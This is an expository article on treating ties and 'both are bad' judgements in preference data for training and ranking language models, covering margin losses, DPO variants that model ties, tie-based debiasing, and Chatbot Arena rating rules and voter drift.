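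$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin is larger when annotators saw a bigger difference between two replies, so the reward model has to score them further apart to reach the same loss.

In an illustrative case, the margin is 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", and the reward model currently scores the preferred reply 1 point higher. The loss is then $-\ln \sigma(1)$, or 0.31, for the weak preference and $-\ln \sigma(0)$, or 0.69, for the strong one. The score gap has to grow to 2 points before the loss for the strong preference falls to 0.31. The gradient that widens the gap is also nearly twice as large for the strong preference, at 0.50 compared with 0.27.

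*Llama 2* reports that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Meta's researchers considered those pairs the most important for improving the chat model. In testing, the reward models already agreed with the annotator most often on those pairs.

| Annotator's answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
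|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the models could barely predict the winners in the last row. Annotators probably guessed some of those winners. Others may reflect a real difference that the annotator noticed and the reward model missed, but the two cases can't be told apart from the accuracy figures alone.

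Other evidence for margins is mixed. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied each pair's ordinary loss by its strength, because this had worked better than a margin in tests for the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A "much better" pair with a strength of 3 then counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. In a separate test of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a version with a margin based on quality scores picked the preferred response 76.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary version, a difference of about six pairs out of 1,500.

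All of these methods depend on raters using words such as "much" in the same way, and Wang and colleagues found signs that they do not. Annotators from one company, Scale AI, judged the general, science and code pairs, and the final labels were most often near "better" for one side or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, judged the multilingual pairs, where the labels clustered around zero. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the replies differed less. If training made the difference, a loss multiplied by preference strength gives Scale AI's annotators more influence for no good reason.

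### Dropping ties, or naming a winner anyway

Developers who use DPO usually train only on clear preferences. For Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which one reply was "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar replies. Qwen2's developers used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, so close pairs were rarely used in training.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tested whether this is wise. The researchers, from the University of Cambridge, trained models to translate Chinese and French into English and to summarise Reddit posts. For each sentence, a model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the summaries, they trained a DPO model on all the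 data and counted the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

In the data for ordinary DPO, each tied pair was labelled with a winner, even if its lead was small. Adding these pairs made performance worse on all three tasks, and the best models were trained only on clear pairs. The models trained with ties also stayed closer to the reference model. This is expected from the mathematics of DPO, because if people would split evenly over two responses, the ideal model keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model.

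Developers who use ordinary DPO therefore seem right to drop ties rather than name a winner. They could also keep the ties and change the loss. The Cambridge researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, which give a tie its own probability. They assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time.

The table compares five ways to treat a pair that the rater called a tie. The numbers are slopes of the loss and show how strongly training pushes on the reward gap. A positive number means the push increases A's lead over B, and a negative number means the push reduces it.

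| Treatment of the tie | Push when A and B have equal rewards | Push when A is 2 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0 | 0 |
| Record A as the winner | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| Give each side half a vote | 0 | −0.38 |
| Use Davidson's formula | 0 | −0.23 |
| Use Rao and Kupper's formula | 0 | −0.67 |

Recording a winner for a tied pair does the most damage when the model already gives both responses equal rewards, because training then pushes the rewards apart. Half-votes and both formulas leave equal rewards alone and shrink the gap when the rewards differ, though some shrink it more strongly than others.

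With either formula, the researchers could add ties without the loss of quality they saw in ordinary DPO. This shows that ties need not do harm, but it doesn't show that they help. None of the ties came from people, and two translations with nearly equal automatic scores may still differ in ways a reader would notice.

### Do ties improve the model?

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, make the stronger claim that ties can improve training. Their method also puts Rao and Kupper's threshold into DPO. For a clear preference, the loss is the same as Meta's margin loss, except that every pair has the same margin, $\alpha$. For a tie, the loss is

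$$-\ln \frac{e^{2\alpha}-1}{(1+e^{d+\alpha})(1+e^{-d+\alpha})}$$

where $d$ is the reward gap. This loss is smallest when $d$ is zero. The researchers say they set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives two equal responses a 24% chance of a tie and each of them a 38% chance of winning.

They also counted ties in existing data. In UltraFeedback, a popular training set, GPT-4 gave both responses the same quality score in 17.0% of pairs, and in a smaller version of the set it did so in 12.1%. In a public set of votes from Chatbot Arena, where people judge the responses, 29.4% were ties.

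Guo and colleagues trained the language models Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on different mixtures of clear pairs and ties. The table shows how often the trained Mistral models favoured the preferred response in 1,500 test pairs. Ordinary DPO treated one response in each tied pair as the winner.

| Training data | DPO | TODO, α = 0.1 | TODO, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% | 77.3% |
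| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% | 77.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |

Ties lowered the accuracy of ordinary DPO on both datasets, as in the Cambridge experiments. For TODO, ties labelled by GPT-4 lowered it slightly and those labelled by people raised it. That gain was 1.7 percentage points, or 25 of the 1,500 pairs, with $\alpha$ = 0.1, but only five pairs with 0.5, which could easily be chance. The stated $\alpha$ for the paper's main comparison with other methods is 0.5, but the values in it are those for 0.1.

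These results may still underestimate the value of ties. Every training set had 20,000 pairs, so the one with 17% ties had 3,400 fewer clear preferences. A developer who has already collected votes chooses instead between 16,600 clear pairs alone and the same pairs plus 3,400 ties. If replacing clear pairs with ties does no harm, keeping all the clear pairs and adding ties may well help, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

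They also report better scores on MT-Bench, a test in which a version of GPT-4 marks a model's replies to 80 questions. After training on Chatbot Arena data with ties, TODO's score rose from 5.52 to 5.83 with $\alpha$ at 0.1, and from 5.69 to 5.78 with $\alpha$ at 0.5. Ordinary DPO also improved, from 5.50 to 5.71, although its accuracy on the preference test had fallen. With only 80 questions, these differences are weak evidence about the value of ties.

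Much of TODO's advantage over DPO also appears when the training data contains no ties. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral averaged 71.0% after TODO training without ties and 66.2% after DPO. Adding ties raised TODO's average to 71.2% at best, and lowered it to 67.4% when ties made up 30% of the data. Most of the gain probably comes from TODO's constant margin for clear preferences, which makes it differ from DPO even without ties.

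Neither the Cambridge experiments nor Guo and colleagues' main comparisons include the obvious simple alternative of keeping the ordinary DPO loss and giving tied responses half a vote each. Christiano and colleagues had already trained reward models this way in 2017. The experiments support changing how training handles ties, but they do not show that the change requires a new formula.

### Ties made to order

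More recent work uses ties to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson from clear preferences. If longer replies win more often in the training data, a model may learn that length itself is good. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a reward model trained on the English comparisons picked a short correct response over a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect response was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual comparisons, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

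Collecting more votes of the same kind does not solve this, because length will still predict the winner. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) instead add pairs in which length (or another irrelevant feature) cannot help predict which response is better. Their software rewrites a preferred response so that the feature changes but the quality stays about the same. The original and the rewrite form a tie.

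For a tie, either version is equally likely to be labelled the winner in the training data. On average, each version gets half a vote, so the tie changes nothing if the model already gives both the same reward. A developer can therefore save computing time by selecting the ties on which the model makes the largest mistakes.

Moya and colleagues derive two ways to select ties. The more precise method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features, after accounting for the opposing effect of the original preferences. Some ties increase that reliance, because correcting for one feature can make the model rely more on another. This estimate takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

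The method that needs less computation measures the reward gap $d$ between the two versions and keeps the ties with the largest gaps, in either direction. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $d\tanh(d/2)$, so a tie with a gap of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2. The formula holds only for small amounts of added data, because training on one tie can make a similar tie redundant. Moya and colleagues report that both methods used fewer ties than random selection and reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much.

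The method depends on the developer being right about what is irrelevant. If users prefer shorter answers, pairs that differ only in length are not ties, and training on them as ties will teach the model to ignore something people care about.

Pairs voted "equally good" cannot readily replace these rewrites. A person may call two replies equal because one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Giving them equal rewards matches that judgement, but the pair does not isolate length or any other single feature.

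## Public chatbot voting, with buttons for "tie" and "both are bad"

OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA chose their raters and told them what to look for, whereas Chatbot Arena lets anyone question two anonymous chatbots on its website and vote. The votes determine a public leaderboard. In its log from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% of votes were "tie" and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third named no winner. The two options mean different things, but rating calculations have usually treated them alike.

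### Four buttons and very little guidance

A visitor types any prompt, and the platform selects two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then presses one of four buttons to pick A, pick B, call a tie or reject both answers as bad. The platform reveals the models' names only after the vote, so the names cannot influence it. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the platform at the time, added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023.

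The platform, later called LMArena and now Arena, lets voters set their own standard. LMArena tells visitors that they may find two responses to be a tie, or that neither is up to their standards, and adds "You decide." Visitors may therefore disagree on whether two mediocre answers are a tie or both bad, and some may check the facts while others look only at the formatting.

Visitors have an advantage over hired raters because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. But two votes rarely cover the same comparison, so researchers can't use this data to measure inter-annotator agreement or self-consistency. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes and found that over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair appeared only once.

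The variety of prompts also makes small differences between models harder to detect. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on the Arena as on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts.

### How ratings count a vote without a winner

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model because the model has a good record with pairwise comparisons, is quick to compute and can include other features, such as an answer's style. The basic model handles only wins and losses, so Arena needs a rule for counting "tie" and "both are bad" votes.

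In the forum thread *Human level representation?*, a user quoted early rating code that gave each model half a win for either button. The code used Elo, the chess system, which changes a model's rating after each vote by

$$K(y - E)$$

where $y$ is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss), $E$ is the result the ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose A is 200 points ahead, so $E$ is 0.76 for A, and $K$ is 10. A gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. After a tie, A loses 2.6 points and B gains 2.6. If the voter presses "both are bad", B gains the same 2.6 points for an answer that the voter rejected.

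The same forum user proposed counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. Human intelligence would then be an extra competitor on the leaderboard, with a rating that represented the standard voters expect, so the ratings would still reflect the judgement that both answers were bad.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the Arena's ratings that counts a draw as both a win and a loss, which also pulls the two models' ratings closer together. The rule may have changed since then, but readers can check the current one because LMArena (2025) publishes its ranking code and has logged changes to the method since September 2025.

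Two models are tied on the leaderboard when the data cannot reliably separate them, which can happen even if no voter ever pressed "tie". LMArena therefore reports a range of possible ranks beside each model's score.

### Ratings that ignore draws

Tang and colleagues tested whether draws should affect ratings. They used 106,000 votes on text chats, 24,000 on AI search tools and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. That share probably includes "both are bad" votes, since plain ties made up only 19% of the earlier log.

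The researchers went through each set of votes in chronological order. For each vote, a rating system predicted the result from the current ratings, then updated them. It predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. In one version, the system updated the ratings after every vote. In another, it still had to predict draws but didn't update the ratings after them.

| Rating system | Average relative improvement from ignoring draws |
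|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gains did not come from having fewer updates. The gains were small, however. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the image votes, accuracy rose from 46.96% to 47.46%, or one more correct prediction in 200. The result is interesting because predictions improved slightly even when a third of the votes had no effect on the ratings.

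All four systems updated their ratings vote by vote. A leaderboard that fits all votes at once depends less on the last few results, so ignoring draws might improve it less.

#### Easy questions and close contests

Tang and colleagues suspected that a draw often reflects the prompt more than the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of votes are normally draws, that would mean 48% on prompts rated 0 for difficulty. For example, two competent models will both correctly name the capital of France, so the voter has little reason to prefer either answer.

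The share of draws did not rise or fall steadily across the scales. Apart from prompts rated zero, only the most subjective prompts differed clearly from the average, with fewer draws. The labels also come from a language model, and its difficulty ratings may not match what ordinary users find difficult.

Combining "tie" and "both are bad" votes could also hide a link between prompt difficulty and "both are bad", because easy prompts should produce pairs of good answers and hard prompts should produce pairs of bad ones. Analysing the two buttons separately would show whether the combined total hides such a link.

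Tang and colleagues also found that draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings than between others. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely. Lee, by contrast, found that ties were almost twice as common in close contests as in well-sampled contests generally. The two studies may count different votes as ties. Lee's median tie rate of 11.4% is so low that it probably excludes "both are bad" votes, which can occur whether or not the models are evenly matched. Lee's main analysis also has only 34 pairs of models, six of them close, so neither result is conclusive.

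A tie on an easy question is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. This is a reason to leave such ties out of a capability ranking, but not out of a measure of how often users notice a difference.

### How many votes a close contest needs

Lee also estimates how many votes are needed to detect a fairly close lead, at the 10th percentile, under a third, deliberately harsh method of counting ties. For all three methods, the target is a 90% chance of detecting the lead.

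| How ties count | Lead over an even split | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half a vote for each side | 10.5 points | 300 |
| A loss for one particular model | 9.3 points | 385 |

The totals are doubtful. Lee's formula for the number of votes is

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the lead as a fraction. It gives about 149, 239 and 304 for these leads, so the published figures are roughly a quarter higher. The paper's main results also give a lead of 8.2 points and 395 votes for the same percentile with ties dropped. The proportions in the table do fit the formula, with half-votes requiring about 60% more votes than dropping ties and the harsh rule about twice as many.

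Even the 60% figure overstates how many extra votes a project needs if it counts ties as half-votes. If a fifth of votes are ties, a project has to collect about 230 votes to get 186 decisive ones. The formula also assumes that every vote goes wholly to one side, but half-votes vary less, as the image-quality simulation showed. Allowing for this reduces the 300 votes to about 240. A project therefore needs roughly the same number of votes under either rule and can choose between them on other grounds.

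The third rule instead tests whether a model wins more than half of all votes outright, which is a much stronger claim than being preferred more often than its rival.

### Harsher verdicts on models that did not change

A tie depends only on the two answers in front of the voter, but "both are bad" also depends on what the voter expects from a chatbot. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the difference with a simple model. The voter perceives answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, and has a minimum acceptable quality $r$. The voter presses "both are bad" when

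$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Which answer the voter prefers depends on whether $q_A$ or $q_B$ is higher, not on $r$. If people's expectations rise, they should reject more pairs without changing their minds about which answer is better.

To test this, Chen and colleagues needed models that stayed the same while voters' expectations could change. Companies often update a model without renaming it, so of the 129 models in the log, they excluded the 23 whose names could refer to changing versions. They kept dated versions such as gpt-4-0314 and models whose files were public and fixed. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models.

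They then estimated the trend within pairs:

$$P(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_p + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

Each pair $p$ has its own level, $\alpha_p$. A pair of weak models can therefore have more rejected answers than a pair of strong ones without affecting $\beta$, which measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed over time.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. A simpler comparison used the 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

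Preferences between the models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model won about 66.5% of decisive votes, with no upward or downward trend. Its share fell during the first months of voting in 2023, when the site had few votes and a small set of early models. The 2024 result is more reliable because 92% of the votes on unchanged pairs date from that year.

The extra "both are bad" votes almost entirely replaced votes for one of the two responses, while the share of ties barely changed. So many of the people who pressed the button could probably have picked a winner, and counting their votes as ties loses that preference.

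#### Prompts, models and the voting page

Rejections could also have increased for reasons other than a change in the voters. Visitors may have been asking harder questions, the companies may have been running the same models with different settings, or a redesign may have made the button more prominent. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis many times to check these explanations.

| Votes or adjustment | Change in "both are bad", points a month |
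|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | +1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | +1.63 |
| Only easy English prompts with no follow-up | +1.30 |
| Only dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic | +1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | +1.16 |
| Only trends between one edit of the voting page and the next | +1.03 |

The check on answer length can detect hidden changes in how a company runs a model, since a new system prompt or output limit would often make answers longer or shorter. It would not detect a change that made answers worse without changing their length.

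The researchers found 56 changes in the voting page's public code, eleven of them large. The share of "both are bad" votes jumped by about 1.6 percentage points, up or down, around the large changes, but by the same amount around arbitrary dates. Each change is dated to when programmers edited the code, which may not be when visitors saw the result.

On 7 August 2024, traffic rose by almost a third and "both are bad" votes rose by 8.7 points, a jump that remains unexplained. Leaving out that last week reduces the overall trend only to 1.56 points a month, but the jump suggests that a sudden influx of visitors can change how people vote on an open site.

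A change in prompts is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the log has no text. Chen and colleagues could match prompts by difficulty tag but not by exact wording. Within a tag such as "complexity", people may have made harder requests as they learned what chatbots could do. In the log's subset of frequently repeated prompts, the trend was about as large, at 1.61 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

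#### The same voters and new ones

The share also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, and by 2.30 points when the same address judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. This suggests that the rise didn't come only from a change in who votes, such as enthusiasts voting first and sceptics later. However, an address is only a rough stand-in for a person, since a family or office can share one.

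People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month. They had no earlier votes on the site to influence them, but may have used better chatbots elsewhere.

Visitors did not seem to judge more harshly right after seeing one excellent answer. The strength of the models in their previous comparison had almost no relation to their next verdict, so any change in expectations probably builds up slowly.

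Rising expectations are a good explanation for all this, but people may also be reading more closely and noticing faults they once missed, and the votes can't distinguish the two. Prompts may have become harder as well, even from the same voter, because someone who becomes more demanding may ask harder questions. An experiment could settle this by having people use stronger or weaker chatbots, then showing them saved answers to the same prompts.

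Across the whole site, the average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" went from 19.4% of votes at the start to 20.6% at the end. The forum user's imaginary human competitor would therefore have risen on the leaderboard along with the models.

#### The effect on ratings

When "both are bad" counts as a tie, changes in how often people choose it affect the ratings. Suppose a model wins two thirds of decisive votes, while 19% of all votes are "tie" and 10% are "both are bad". If "both are bad" rises to 24% and takes votes from both models in proportion to their wins, the model still wins two thirds of decisive votes. But if each "tie" or "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, its score falls from 62% to 59.5%, and its lead shrinks from 84 Elo points to 67. Someone comparing the two leads would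 think the weaker model had improved relative to the stronger one.

The two models stay in the same order, so this affects a ranking less than a claim about the size of the gap between them. Dropping all votes that name no winner, including ordinary ties, would keep the lead at 120 points throughout, but only because the voters who still name a winner have the same preferences as before. Dropping only the "both are bad" votes would make the decline smaller, from 94 points to 89.

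### A correction with reference pairs

If voters become harsher towards all models, a researcher can measure the shift in one group of unchanged models and subtract it from the results for another group. For example, suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises between January and May by 8 percentage points for one model and by 7 points for pairs of other unchanged models. Subtracting the 7 points leaves a rise of 1 point that is specific to the first model.

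Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly shifts only from pairs that did not include it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

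The correction removes any drift that affects all the models alike, whatever the cause. It would also work if everyone's prompts had become harder. Its success therefore shows that the models shared the drift, but doesn't establish that expectations caused it.

This is the comparison a company needs to tell whether an update damaged its chatbot. To learn whether users are satisfied today, it should also look at the uncorrected figure, because users can be disappointed by an answer that would have satisfied last year's users. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both.

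Arena kept old models in circulation for other reasons, and visitors gave them new prompts each time. A stricter version would repeatedly show voters the same saved prompts and answers, keeping both the task and the models constant.

### "Both good", "both bad" and "both unacceptable"

The Arena has no "both are good" button, so "tie" covers two excellent answers, two passable ones and, for a lenient voter, two poor ones. In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) replaced the tie with two options, "both are good" and "both are bad". Fifteen annotators chose among the four options separately for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice.

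When criteria are rated separately, an annotator can mark both responses as untruthful and still prefer one overall. An Arena voter cannot express both judgements with a single click. The four options also lack one for two equally mediocre responses, which are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Annotators have to classify them as one or the other, and may do so differently.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the project's later dataset, uses the same five criteria, now in seven languages, but records only A, B or a tie. Its English part has 1,242 comparisons, the same number as the earlier dataset, so the researchers probably merged "both are bad" with "tie". Anyone using only the later labels cannot tell whether a tie means two harmless responses or two dangerous ones.

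This matters most where ties are common. They made up 94.6% of the judgements on safety and 72.4% on truthfulness, but 13.8% on overall quality. Most of the safety ties were presumably between two harmless responses, since the prompts were mostly ordinary questions and requests for summaries. Some of the truthfulness ties, however, may have been between two untruthful responses.

The tie rate also varied between languages. Annotators called 2.5% of the Hindi pairs a tie for naturalness and 95.1% of the French ones, although both sets of prompts came from the same 20 English originals. The models may write better in some languages than in others, but a gap this wide suggests that the groups of annotators also had different standards for a tie, despite their training and written guidelines.

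Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe *CoArena*, an arena their company runs for comparing AI agents that operate a computer. Two agents carry out the same task at the same time, and a judge watches recordings of both before voting. The judge can choose a winner, a tie, "both unacceptable" or no verdict. The software saves "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie in the ratings. If a judge gives no verdict, the software records the reason and offers the comparison to someone else, and the ratings don't change.

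A separate "both are bad" label lets a researcher track failures over time without changing the ratings. But counting that vote as half a win for each side still discards any preference the judge had between the two rejected results, as happens on Chatbot Arena and in *ReFigBench*.

To address another weakness of open voting, Kovuru and Jannu's system assigns three judges to a random sample of comparisons, which makes it possible to measure agreement. An agent wins only if it gets more votes than its rival and more than the ties and "both unacceptable" votes combined. One vote for A, one tie and one "both unacceptable" count as a tie, while two votes for A and one "both unacceptable" count as a win for A. The paper illustrates the method with invented votes and simulations, so it has no evidence on how often judges agree or how they use the "both unacceptable" button.

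Chen and colleagues propose a more thorough separation, in which every voter picks the better answer and then says whether the answers are acceptable. A vote could then record that A is better and that neither is good enough. This requires at least one more click, and nobody has yet tested on the Arena whether visitors would accept that.
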